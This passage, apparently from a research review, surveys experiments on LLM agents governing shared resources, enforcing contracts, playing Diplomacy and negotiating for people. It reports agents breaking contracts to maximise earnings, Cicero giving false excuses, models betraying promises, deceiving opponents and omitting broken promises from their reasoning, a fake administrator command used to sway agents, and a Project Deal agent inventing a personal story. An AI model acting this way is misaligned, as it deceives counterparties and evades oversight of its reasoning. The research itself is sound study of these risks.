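The rules that agents could propose in *CoopEval* fit a fixed template. Rehm gave agents much more freedom in GovSim-SelfGovern, the 2026 version of the fishery in which each of five agents needs 7 units a round to survive. The agents talk after each harvest, and any of them can propose a law written as a short computer program. The law can limit catches, take back any excess, tax and redistribute savings, or remove a member from the fishery. Software tests each proposal on a copy of the game and sends faulty ones back for repair. Voters then see a one-sentence summary of the law and a list of its immediate effects. If a majority approves the law, it runs automatically every round until the agents repeal it.

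Each condition had 40 runs, five with each of eight models. With a lake that stayed at full size, 21 runs (52.5%) lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving when there were no laws, compared with 30 (75%) when there were. If laws made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time. However, Rehm ran six such tests, and correcting for that raises the figure to 21%, so the result is promising at most.

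Much of the gain came from Claude Haiku 4.5. Without laws, its groups emptied the lake within a few rounds every time. With laws, four out of five groups avoided this. Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws, dropping from three successes to one. Groups without laws could also talk and promise to fish less, so the laws probably helped mainly by ensuring that nobody could profit from breaking a limit.

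Laws made almost no difference when fish were scarce. When the lake's capacity was reduced to 65 units, 2 runs out of 40 avoided starvation with laws and 2 without. In the harshest version, capacity was 56 units and the lake yielded at most 28 units a round, enough for four agents but not for five, who need 35. One run in 40 avoided starvation with laws, and none did without them.

### Why the agents voted down removal laws

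In the harshest version, a group without savings had to lose a member or let someone starve. In response, the agents proposed 118 laws that named the members to be removed in their list of effects, but only two passed.

Self-protection explains some of the rejections. Almost all removal laws used a general rule, such as "remove the newest members", so an agent might learn only from the software's preview that its own law would remove it. In the runs without extended reasoning, agents voted for removal laws they had written 66% of the time when the preview listed only other agents, and 19% of the time when it listed the agent that wrote the law.

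But the agents who would have stayed also usually voted no. Of the 118 laws, 91 would have removed at least two members at once, and only one of those passed. Agents voted for these laws 6% of the time when they would have been removed and 18% of the time when they were safe. A Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent proposed the law that passed, which removed four of the five members, including the proposer. Three of those four voted for it, and the remaining member survived to the end.

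Support for removing an agent depended on how the ballot presented the removal. Rehm took a law from one of the runs and had all eight models vote on different versions of it. When the law removed an agent immediately and the ballot named the victim, 8% of votes were in favour. When the same removal would happen only if the stock later fell below a threshold, 55% were. A matching law that protected the agent got about 60% whether it took effect immediately or depended on the threshold, so the delay alone did not raise support.

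Two-thirds of those voting on the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most had not simply missed it. In a follow-up, an immediate removal that didn't name the victim still got only 15% support, while a delayed one that did got 33%. Naming the victim of a delayed removal reduced support by about 39 percentage points when the victim was the voter, but by only 5.5 when it was someone else. Whoever designs the ballot could therefore greatly influence which laws a group of agents adopts.

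The rejected laws might not have saved many groups. Rehm also ran a version in which one agent could enact laws without a vote. All 32 removal laws proposed there took effect, but only 6 of 40 runs avoided starvation. Removal may have come too late in many runs. All seven groups that first removed someone in the first three rounds avoided starvation, compared with one of the six that waited until the seventh round or later. Rehm warns that the groups that acted early may have been in better shape to begin with.

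Extended reasoning helped more than abolishing the vote, raising the number of successful runs from 1 to 11. All 11 succeeded by removing members. Reasoning made agents more willing to accept a sacrifice for the group here, whereas in many one-shot dilemmas it tends to make them less willing. But voting out a colleague is an unusual form of cooperation, and many people would prefer agents that hesitate to do it.

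### What a reserve fund changed

In another version of the harshest game, the group began with 100 units in a common treasury, which the agents could spend only by passing a law. Successful runs again rose from 1 to 11, but this time all five agents remained in 10 of the 11. Proposals to remove a named agent fell from 118 to 15.

The fund made the problem much easier. A lake with a capacity of 56 leaves five agents 7 units short each round, or 84 over twelve rounds. A fund of 100 covers the whole shortfall if the group fishes sustainably, so nobody had to leave. The fund removed most of the loss without making agents better at dividing it.

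Even so, five of the eight models never succeeded, although they had enough to feed everyone. Qwen 3.5 Flash succeeded in all five of its runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 succeeded in three each. GPT-5.4 Nano proposed no laws, so its groups starved while the treasury was full.

### When nothing enforces the agreement

GovSim-SelfGovern has the same free enforcer as *CoopEval*, since laws run by themselves. Two other 2026 experiments show what happens without one.

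In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents running the same model crossed a board of red and blue squares. Entering a square used up a chip of the same colour, but each player started with chips of only one colour, so on many boards it needed the other's help. Players could promise to supply chips for some of each other's later moves. On average, they failed to keep 32% of these promises. The rate was 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94% for Qwen3-30B. Some failures were deliberate, while in others the player had run out of chips.

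The players could also negotiate a contract before moving. In one version, a program stored the terms and transferred the chips automatically. This raised the players' combined score from 77% of the maximum to 89%. In another version, the contract was written in ordinary language, and a separate model read the negotiation each turn to decide whether the contract covered a move. The table covers boards on which neither player could finish alone.

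| Agreement | Games in which both players finished |
|---|---|
| Promises only | 61% |
| Contract carried out by a program | 79% |
| Contract in ordinary language, read by a judge model | 46% |

The ordinary-language contracts covered about as many squares as the other contracts, but both kinds usually covered too few for players to reach the goal. Players with an ordinary-language contract made fewer further deals, often because they thought the contract was enough. So a contract can do harm if it makes the parties feel safer than they are.

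On boards where one player could finish alone, contracts enforced by a program raised the weaker player's score by 68% but gave the stronger player no clear gain. The stronger player usually signed anyway. A better negotiator might refuse or demand more in return, so agreement on these contracts may be harder to reach once agents bargain well.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on a task closer to business. A customer pays a caterer in instalments, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers meals over eleven weeks. Nothing enforces the contract. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol each played both roles, and each was told to maximise its own earnings. Each model's partner was a program that kept to the contract until the model broke it, then stopped dealing.

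The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and the role. The highest rate was for GPT-5.6-Sol as the customer. It typically withheld the last payment once all the food had arrived, which earned it an average of 366 points, compared with 344 for a program that kept to the contract. In one game, Claude Opus 5 as the caterer delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, then stopped. Easier contracts did not make the models more reliable, so the difficulty of complying does not explain the breaches.

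Sajja and colleagues sharply reduced the breach rate, to between 2.8% and 13.1%, by adding a sentence to the prompt that either forbade the agents to break a contract first or told them that they would deal with the same partner again. But the agents then earned less, and as caterers they earned much less than the program that kept its contracts. An owner who wants an agent to earn as much as possible therefore has a reason to leave that sentence out. Sajja and colleagues conclude that reliable contracts will need real institutional incentives.

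The most serious objection to relying on contracts between agents is that someone has to enforce them. A contract solves the prisoner's dilemma by turning a promise to cooperate into a promise to pay. If nobody can collect the payment, an agent gains by breaking the second promise, just as it would have gained by breaking the first.

### Who could enforce agreements between agents

Some enforcement already exists for ordinary purchases. A marketplace or payment company can hold the customer's money until the goods arrive, charge a deposit and ban anyone who cheats. In the catering game, the customer could not have kept the last payment after the final delivery if a third party had held it from the start. But a payment company can more easily confirm that the food arrived than that it was edible, and it may favour the side that brings it more business.

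A court can rule on the quality of a caterer's food and make an agent's owner pay, but courts are too slow and expensive for most of the tiny deals that Krier hopes agents will make. A program that holds both sides' money is cheap and leaves little room for bribery, but it can act only on facts it can read. The program in Wyse and colleagues' game could read each player's position on the board, whereas one enforcing a catering contract would need someone to report what happened in the kitchen.

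Repeated dealing needs no enforcer, and its results in *CoopEval* are the best evidence that agents could sometimes cooperate without one. However, Wyse and colleagues point out that people can start and stop AI agents at will, so an agent may have no lasting reputation to lose. Tying each agent to an identifiable owner would help, because an owner whose agent cheated would lose future business.

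Agreements between governments are the hardest case because no court or marketplace has reliable power over governments. Rival AI developers in different countries would have a similar problem. The experiments on contracts give little reason for optimism about such agreements, although they are among the ones people most want AI to help with.

### A test of whether enforcement can be had

Experimenters could begin by making the enforcer in the prisoner's dilemma fallible. Suppose it catches a defector with probability $q$ and wrongly charges a cooperator with probability $f$, and that anyone it charges pays the other player $t$ points. Cooperation is the better move on average only if

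$$(q-f)\,t>1.$$

With a good enforcer ($q=0.6$, $f=0.1$), the payment must exceed 2 points. With a poor one ($q=0.3$, $f=0.2$), it must exceed 10, which is over five times what a player earns from one round of mutual cooperation. Many sensible players would refuse to sign a contract that might charge them that much by mistake. The experiment should therefore measure both how many agents sign as the enforcer gets worse and how many cooperate afterwards.

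Players should also have to give up points for the enforcer. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation gains each player 1 point, so each member of a pair should be willing to give up to 1 point for an enforcer that works. In a larger group, everyone would prefer that the others contribute, so funding the enforcer is itself a public goods game. *CoopEval* avoids this problem by charging no points for the contract and requiring every player to sign it. Requiring every signature works for three players, but in a group of a hundred a single refusal would block the contract.

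A trial with real money would be even more convincing. A marketplace could let agents trade small services whose quality people sometimes dispute, and randomly assign each deal a held deposit, a quick arbitrator or no enforcement. Researchers should pay some participants to cheat, including by abandoning an agent and returning under a new name. The trial would succeed if enforcement prevented more in losses than it cost, and if both buyers and sellers kept choosing it once they had to pay for it.

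## Whether agreements hold in the game of Diplomacy

Language-model agents break many of the promises they make in the board game Diplomacy. In the most detailed count, from 2025, individual models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises on average. The game rewards betrayal, though, and some of the broken promises were probably mistakes. In a similar game in 2026, newer models kept their promises at least as often as people did, but misled other players in a fifth or more of their negotiations.

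### Why allies betray each other

Seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. The board has 75 provinces, of which 34 contain supply centres, and players can keep one army or fleet for each centre they hold. Everyone starts with three or four, and the first player to reach 18 centres wins. In each spring and autumn turn, the players negotiate in private and then write their orders in secret. All the orders take effect at once.

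All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province fails unless another unit supports it. The supporting unit can belong to a different player, which is the main reason to negotiate. Suppose Germany needs an English fleet's support to drive Russia out of Sweden. England can promise that support and then send the fleet elsewhere, and Germany will find out only when its attack fails. England faces no penalty under the rules for breaking its promise, and the players can't sign enforceable contracts like those in *CoopEval*.

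The win condition makes lasting alliances difficult. If two allies conquered the whole board and shared it equally, each would have 17 centres, one short of victory. Players can agree to a draw, but an ally who wants to win must eventually turn on the other. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) point out in *Welfare Diplomacy* that the standard game is zero-sum, so a player can gain only if another loses. They expect skilled players to put much of their effort into deceiving and undermining others.

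Researchers like Diplomacy because talk matters in it, unlike in chess or Go, and because they can compare what players say with the orders they then give. As in Hanabi, self-play alone prepares agents poorly for playing with people.

### Cicero

In 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, the first AI agent to reach human-level performance in the full game. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how Cicero combined a fairly small language model with a separate planning program. The planner predicted every player's moves from the board and the conversations, then chose moves for Cicero. It also picked moves for Cicero to encourage the other player to make, choosing ones that player might plausibly agree to. The language model then wrote a message to fit both sets of moves. If the plan was to enter Bulgaria with Italian support, for example, the message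 might ask Italy for that support.

Cicero's language model learned from 40,408 online games containing almost 13 million messages. Many of the players were lying, so their later moves did not reliably show what their messages meant. The researchers therefore trained another model on players who seemed truthful, and used that model to label each message with the moves the message implied. Experts rated messages for 126 game situations and judged that 93% of Cicero's fitted its plan, compared with 83% from a version that saw the board but not the planned moves. Filters then removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or would have hurt Cicero's position.

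Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, and the other players were not told that it was an AI. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

Meta tied messages to planned moves partly to make Cicero honest, but Cicero could still deceive players in other ways. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, describes one in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). When Cicero planned to betray someone, the language model produced honest messages about the plan, but the filters rejected them because sending them would have been bad strategy, so Cicero went silent. On the next turn it would often apologise and claim not to have seen the other player's message in time, presumably because people in the training data said this after a silence. Players often accepted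 the excuse and kept working with Cicero.

Another weakness is that the planner recalculated Cicero's moves whenever Cicero sent or received a message, and the new plan did not have to keep earlier promises. Cicero's messages had to match its plan at the time, but it could promise England support and then drop that plan after getting a better offer from France.

### Whether Cicero won by talking

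Cicero's success seems to owe more to tactics than to negotiation. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) had seven copies of Cicero play one another in 180 games. In each game, only three copies could send messages. Depending on the game, the messages were ordinary English, only statements about moves, or random lines from old games. Statements about moves worked best, but they gained players only 0.2 centres more than random lines, a difference that could easily be chance. Playing as France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 centres. However, people might treat a player who talks nonsense worse than copies of Cicero do.

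Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20, but its copies filled 59% of the seats and would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good.

Before each round of talks, the human players recorded the moves they planned. The researchers counted persuasion as successful if a player's final orders included a move that someone had suggested and that was not in the original plan. They also used software to find broken commitments.

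| Sender and recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages flagged as broken commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

By this count, Cicero broke its word less often than people did. However, about half of the messages the software flagged were false alarms, and it could detect only a departure from a specific agreed move, not the betrayal of a general alliance.

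People nevertheless suspected Cicero of lying in 14.4% of the messages it sent them, twice the rate for messages from other people. They knew that an AI was playing and usually worked out which players it controlled, so some of this suspicion may have been distrust of machines. Their suspicions were also unreliable. Recipients caught only five of the 45 messages between people that the senders privately marked as lies.

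People also lied more to Cicero, marking about 5% of their messages to it as lies, compared with 2% of those to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues think the players expected Cicero not to hold a grudge. If the same happens outside games, people may cheat someone's AI delegate more readily than they would cheat that person.

Later work confirms that an agent can be good at Diplomacy without negotiating. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to play a version of the game without talk, and it beat Cicero after training on 1.5% as much data. Betrayal is also possible without talk. Zijlstra recalls a silent game against Diplodocus, another Meta program, whose units repeatedly supported his for no tactical reason. He took this as an offer of friendship and left himself slightly exposed, and Diplodocus immediately attacked.

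### Rewarding peace

Mukobi and colleagues changed the rules so that players could all do well together. In Welfare Diplomacy, each player earns points every winter equal to its supply centres minus its military units. A player with five centres earns nothing if it has five units, but four points if it has only one. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible.

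The best plan for the group is to divide the centres peacefully in the first year and then disband every unit, but a country without an army is easy to invade. Mukobi and colleagues prove that, on a simplified board with at least six players, disarmament can be stable if the other players would rearm and seize a cheater's centres. Disarmament fails if everyone disarms with two years left, because a cheater then has time to take undefended centres but the others don't have time to retaliate.

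The researchers tested six language models from 2023, each in games with copies of itself. GPT-4 did best. Both GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 steadily reduced their armies. Many of the others scored no better than a program that moved at random.

They then put a traitor into games with these peaceful agents. It behaved like GPT-4 until the others had mostly disarmed or three years had passed, then switched to a program trained for conquest. Near the end, or once it held more than ten centres, it disarmed again to collect points. A single traitor gained at the others' expense, although the published score comes from the best of five starting positions, each played only once. The other agents kept disarming beside an obvious aggressor and treating it as well-intentioned.

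### What newer models do with their promises

Cicero needed special training to play Diplomacy. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that lets ordinary language models play the full game by describing the board in text. In their main test, each model tested played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model from Mistral. Larger models generally scored higher. OpenAI's o3 came first, just ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K2.

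o3 led Kimi K2 by 0.65 points when players could talk and by 3.1 points when they could not. The other players rated their relations with o3 much more warmly, and Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its friends. If so, o3 held back because of friendships that nothing enforced.

The researchers also had GPT-4o identify promises made by four of the models, in eight games each, and check them against the next set of orders. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51.2%. The table gives the share broken for each type of promise.

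| Model | Staying out of a conflict | Defence or non-aggression | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral Small | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that models break the promises that would most limit their freedom, but incompetence could explain much of the same pattern. To keep a promise to attack or support, a model has to give a correct order at the right moment, and between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid. The prompt also listed the legal ways for a model to support its own units but not those of other players, so a model had to work out for itself how to give the support it had promised. A promise not to attack is much easier to keep, so Kimi K2's 49.3% in the second column is better evidence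 of betrayal than any figure in the last two columns. The judging was also imperfect, since three versions of GPT-4o agreed only moderately about a sample of messages, and copies of one model may share the same mistakes.

In one game, Kimi K2 threatened Italy, played by Devstral-Small, with war unless it withdrew its armies. Italy withdrew them, and Kimi K2 later invaded anyway. In another game, Kimi K2 surrendered Constantinople to o3 in return for a ceasefire. o3 kept attacking, and Kimi K2 ended the game by passing o3 information about Italy's plans. These are only two games, but in both, one side made a concession in exchange for a promise that nobody could enforce.

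Duffy and colleagues also tested how easily agents could win over players who regarded them as enemies. Lies improved relations in 11% of attempts, while a message disguised as an administrator's command did so in 31%. The target was always Mistral Small, and a stronger model might resist better.

### Talking like a person

Since Cicero was less persuasive than people, developers may want agents to negotiate more like people. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025), a language model labelled messages from human games with eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. Players who used any of the eight tended to gain more centres that year. The correlation was strongest for discussing moves (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the gains,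 because players who wrote more used more of every tactic, and success may give a player more to talk about.

Li and colleagues then had three fairly small models reply to messages from 1,000 points in human games. All three offered less reassurance and shared fewer personal thoughts than people did. A model trained mainly to reason about mathematics and code was the furthest from human style. Further training on 18,420 messages from successful human players brought all three closer to that style. The researchers did not test whether the retrained models won more often or kept their promises.

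### Evidence from 2026

Stronger models have since played a simpler game against people. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the board game Risk for four players, each with a secret goal of conquering two particular regions. The players can make private deals and send one another troops, but nothing enforces the deals. Forty people played a total of 82 games, with one person facing three AI agents in each, and the researchers repeated the same starting positions with only AI players.

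| Player | Games won | Agreements kept | Negotiations with a deceptive message |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.5% | 65.4% | Not measured |
| Average of six models | 22.0% | 70.2% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.6% | 77.7% | 31.2% |

The difference in reliability between people and the average model could be due to chance, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was clearly more reliable than people. It was also more deceptive than the average model, judging by its private reasoning. An agent can keep its explicit agreements and still mislead others, for example by hiding that its goal conflicts with theirs.

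Talk mattered more here than it had for Cicero. Agents that could negotiate won 22.2% of games, compared with 12.3% for agents that could not. Instructing the negotiating agents to deceive when necessary raised their win rate to 32.7%. Most of that gain was available without telling them to deceive, even though each game had one winner. Instructions to bargain harder or to seek more support each raised the rate to 30.9%, about three fewer wins in 162 games than with the instruction to deceive.

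Agents were again selectively silent in *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player war game. They disclosed 41% of their tank production to their opponents but only 14% of the silos they built. They may have been hiding the silos or may have forgotten to mention them. Of the messages sent by players who were losing near the end of the game, 28% contained threats that the sender could not carry out.

Broken promises are common in simpler games too. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine leading models in six one-round games in which players publicly announced their moves before choosing them. The models departed from their announced moves in about 56.6% of scenarios. Some departures helped the other players, so not all were betrayals. When they broke a promise, most of the models usually did not mention it in their reasoning. A monitor that searches an agent's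 reasoning for an intention to cheat could therefore miss many broken promises.

### Goals and commitment

A high rate of betrayal in Diplomacy is weak evidence of how an agent would behave with a different goal. Duffy and colleagues instructed each model to achieve "world domination" and to expand aggressively, so a model that kept every promise might have been disobeying its instructions. Mukobi and colleagues found that agents captured far fewer centres from one another under the welfare rules than under the standard ones. A purchasing agent whose owner wants to keep a supplier for years is more like the agents playing under the welfare rules.

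But in Sajja and colleagues' catering game, an instruction to maximise earnings was enough to make agents break their word, and many owners will want their agents to maximise earnings. The Diplomacy results are therefore a fair warning about deals in which an agent can gain by cheating and will not need the other side again.

An agent's skill in negotiation is no evidence that it will keep its agreements. In a coordination tool, a warm, fluent agent may get people to agree to a plan and then abandon it, and Wongkamjan and colleagues' players caught so few lies that users can't be expected to notice in time. The tool's developers would need to record each promise and compare it with what the agent does next. They could also fix the weakness in Cicero's design by making the planner treat a promise as binding unless the agent warns the other party before breaking it. With this rule, an agent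 would probably win fewer games of Diplomacy, because a warning gives the victim time to defend, but the other party needs that warning in a tool meant to help people keep agreements.

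## Whether agents bargain well for the people they represent

In simple trades between two parties, language-model agents almost always reach a deal when one is possible, and the stronger models almost never accept one that loses money. Agents vary much more in how good a deal they get, and many haggle for longer than they need to. The side with the stronger agent often gets better terms, and people with the weaker agent may not notice. Researchers have barely tested agreements that need the consent of many parties.

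### What counts as a good bargain

Suppose someone will sell a bicycle for £60 or more and a buyer will pay up to £100. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. Their gains add up to £40, which economists call the surplus. At a price of £90, the seller gains £30 and the buyer £10. A good agent reaches a deal here and gets a reasonable share of the surplus for the person it represents. If the seller's minimum is above the buyer's maximum, a good agent ends the negotiation without a deal.

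When a deal covers more than price, the two sides can also agree on terms that create less value than they could. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) had two agents divide two goods, with 100 units of each. In the basic version, one agent valued the first good at 2 points a unit and the second at 1, and the other agent valued them the opposite way. Together they create 400 points of value if each takes all of the good it prefers, but only 300 if they split both goods evenly. When two small Llama models could talk freely, they agreed in at least 90% of trials, but their agreements created only about 75% of the possible value, roughly what an even split would create.

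An agent must also pursue what its principal wants. Most experiments don't test this because they give the agent a price limit or a formula for its payoff.

### A market in colleagues' belongings

The main exception is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which agents traded real belongings on people's behalf. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell and how their agents should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting the employees. They listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees met afterwards to exchange the goods.

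Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. Many items were so cheap that their owners might not have bothered to haggle over them, which fits the optimists' argument about transaction costs. But the agents knew little about the people they represented. One agent bought a man a snowboard identical to one he already had. Another invented a story about having just moved house while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog.

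Anthropic also ran three copies of the market in parallel, without telling participants how the markets differed. In the real market and one copy, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two copies, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

People represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average than people represented by Haiku. For the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. For example, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Using sales from all four markets, Anthropic estimated that Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku when selling an item and paid $2.45 less when buying one. Each difference is about a fifth of the $12 median price.

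Participants then saw their results from all four markets and ranked them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Participants also rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06.

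The fairness ratings may hide a real difference. If the two ends of the scale stood for buyer and seller, an agent that sold at high prices and bought at low ones would make deals that were unfair in opposite directions, and their ratings would still average about 4. The rankings are better evidence because participants could compare their results side by side. They showed no clear preference, although 28 people are too few to rule out a modest one. Outside an experiment, people see only their own agent's deals, so a disadvantage would be even harder to notice. This is a problem for Krier's argument that users will abandon agents that serve them badly.

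Project Deal was a friendly test. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, the sums were small, one company had made all the agents, and nobody was trying to cheat. The real market used only Opus, so nobody lost money by having the weaker agent.

### How slow haggling destroys value

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba on a harder problem from supply-chain management. A supplier makes a product for $30 a unit, and a retailer sells it for $60. They must agree on a quantity and a total payment. The retailer knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40, but the supplier does not. The two take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both earn nothing if they fail to agree. In the main experiment, each model bargained with a copy of itself.

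| Models | Deals reached | Share of possible surplus | Average rounds | Share left after the cost of delay | Deals that lost one side money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest tier | 100% | 98.9% | 3.25 | 65.3% | 0% |
| Middle tier | 99.9% | 96.4% | 2.93 | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Weakest tier | 96.8% | 91.0% | 2.75 | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| All nine | 98.9% | 95.4% | 2.98 | 66.2% | 6.5% |
| Theoretical benchmark | 100% | 100% | 1.25 | 96.4% | – |

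Liang and Xu made delay reduce the value of a deal by giving each side a discount factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1. A profit agreed in round $t$ counts for only $\delta^{t-1}$ of its face value. Suppose a deal gives each side \$500, and the supplier's factor is 0.9 and the retailer's 0.4. In the first round the deal is worth \$1,000 in total. In the third round the supplier's half is worth $0.9^2\times 500=405$ dollars and the retailer's $0.4^2\times 500=80$, so the total has fallen by more than half. Perfectly rational bargainers usually avoid this loss because they can work out early what the other side will accept. The models instead reached a deal gradually, through offers and rejections.

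Models can rank very differently when delay counts against them. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max captured 98.7% of the possible surplus but took 3.75 rounds on average, the most of any model. When Liang and Xu penalized delay, its score was 50.8%, the lowest of all.

Liang and Xu describe the calculation behind the one-third loss as a stress test. It is not a forecast for real markets, because agents exchange offers in seconds. Losses from delay would be larger if a manager had to approve every offer. Telling agents to hurry might not help, since the strongest models took the most rounds and found the best contracts. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 needed fewer rounds and created about as much value.

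The money-losing deals in the last column are a more immediate concern. The prompt told agents to reject any deal that would lose them money, yet GPT-4o-mini's negotiations ended in such a deal 36.2% of the time and Qwen2.5-14B's 20.0%. These were the only non-reasoning models tested, but they were also the oldest, so the lack of reasoning may not fully explain the result. In most of these deals, the retailer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods. A simple program that checks the expected profit before the agent accepts could catch this mistake.

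### When one side has the better agent

Liang and Xu also paired different models. GPT-5.2 kept about 65% of the surplus when it sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, which kept about 48% when it was the seller. In Project Deal, the stronger of two models from one company also got better prices.

When models from different companies bargained, their strength predicted the results less well. Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% of the surplus when it sold to the strongest models from OpenAI and Google. Gemini-3-Pro kept 47.9% as a seller and 66.7% as a buyer. A firm choosing an agent should therefore test it in the role it will play, against the models it is likely to meet.

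The firm can also influence the split through the prompt. Both agents knew both discount factors, and the one with less to lose from waiting usually did better. Retailers took 70.9% of the surplus when they were patient and the supplier was not, and 40.2% when only the supplier was patient. Rational bargainers would have split the surplus much less evenly, with the retailer taking about 91% in the first case and 13% in the second.

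An owner who needs money quickly could therefore gain by telling the agent to bargain as if there were no rush. But the agents in this experiment had no reason to doubt each other's stated patience, and a real counterpart would. If both owners try it, the delay may also hurt them, because pairs of patient agents took 3.39 rounds, longer than any other combination.

### Why a high deal rate can mislead

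An agent can close every deal by giving in, so its deal rate doesn't measure how well it bargains. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test, TERMS-Bench, in which the opponent is a program with a secret price limit, a level of urgency and an attitude. A language model puts the program's moves into words but cannot change them. Because the researchers know the secret limit, they can calculate how much of the surplus an agent could have won. Each of 13 models played 1,800 negotiations, including some in which no deal was possible.

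| Agent | Deals reached when possible | Share of surplus won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% |
| Simple program with fixed concessions | 99.9% | 38.7% |

ByteDance's Doubao closed more deals than any other model but gained much less from them than Claude Opus 4.6 did. GPT-4o-mini did worse than a program that moved 30% of the way to its own limit with each offer. When no mutually acceptable deal was possible, 12 of the 13 models never agreed to one, and the other almost never did.

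A high share in this table benefits the principal but creates no overall gain, because the agents haggled over a single price and whatever one side won, the other lost. Even if everyone had an agent as good as Claude Opus 4.6, they could not all win 69% of the surplus.

The models were also poor at reading their opponents. All 13 won less when the opponent's messages honestly hinted at its attitude than when they revealed little. Zhang and colleagues found that friendly messages led agents to concede too much, while pressure made them erratic. An opponent could exploit this by being friendly without offering a better price.

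Small errors add up over many deals. In a version with business costs, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592, compared with $48,776 for the best of the simple programs, but still missed 29% of the available profit. GPT-4o-mini missed 80%, and about a third of the deals it closed lost money.

Price is only part of what a buyer wants. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, introduced AgoraBench, a benchmark with nine market settings, including monopoly, payment by instalments and sellers who may lie. They showed people pairs of negotiations, asked which was better, and fitted a score to the answers. The score gives similar weights to the buyer's gain, how far the buyer lowered the seller's opening price, and how closely the purchase matched what the buyer wanted. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this score predicted people's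 choices at 0.80, compared with 0.68 for profit alone.

Oh and colleagues tested old models, but here too the deal rate was a poor guide to how well an agent bargained. GPT-3.5 Turbo closed 88.5% of its deals and Gemini 1.5 Pro closed 80.3%, yet Gemini scored higher. The score is also flawed because it measures the match by comparing descriptions of the goods, so it might have rated the duplicate snowboard in Project Deal a perfect match.

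### What a good prompt can do

In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that was because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. Aggressive buyers did not pay less.

A competition run from MIT found that an agent's instructions can matter a great deal. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) had 253 people from more than 50 countries write prompts for negotiating agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. Each agent negotiated with every other, in about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a tenancy and a job offer. Liang and Xu report that the total later reached 182,812. Entrants scored points for what they won, the total value they created, the impression they left and how quickly they agreed.

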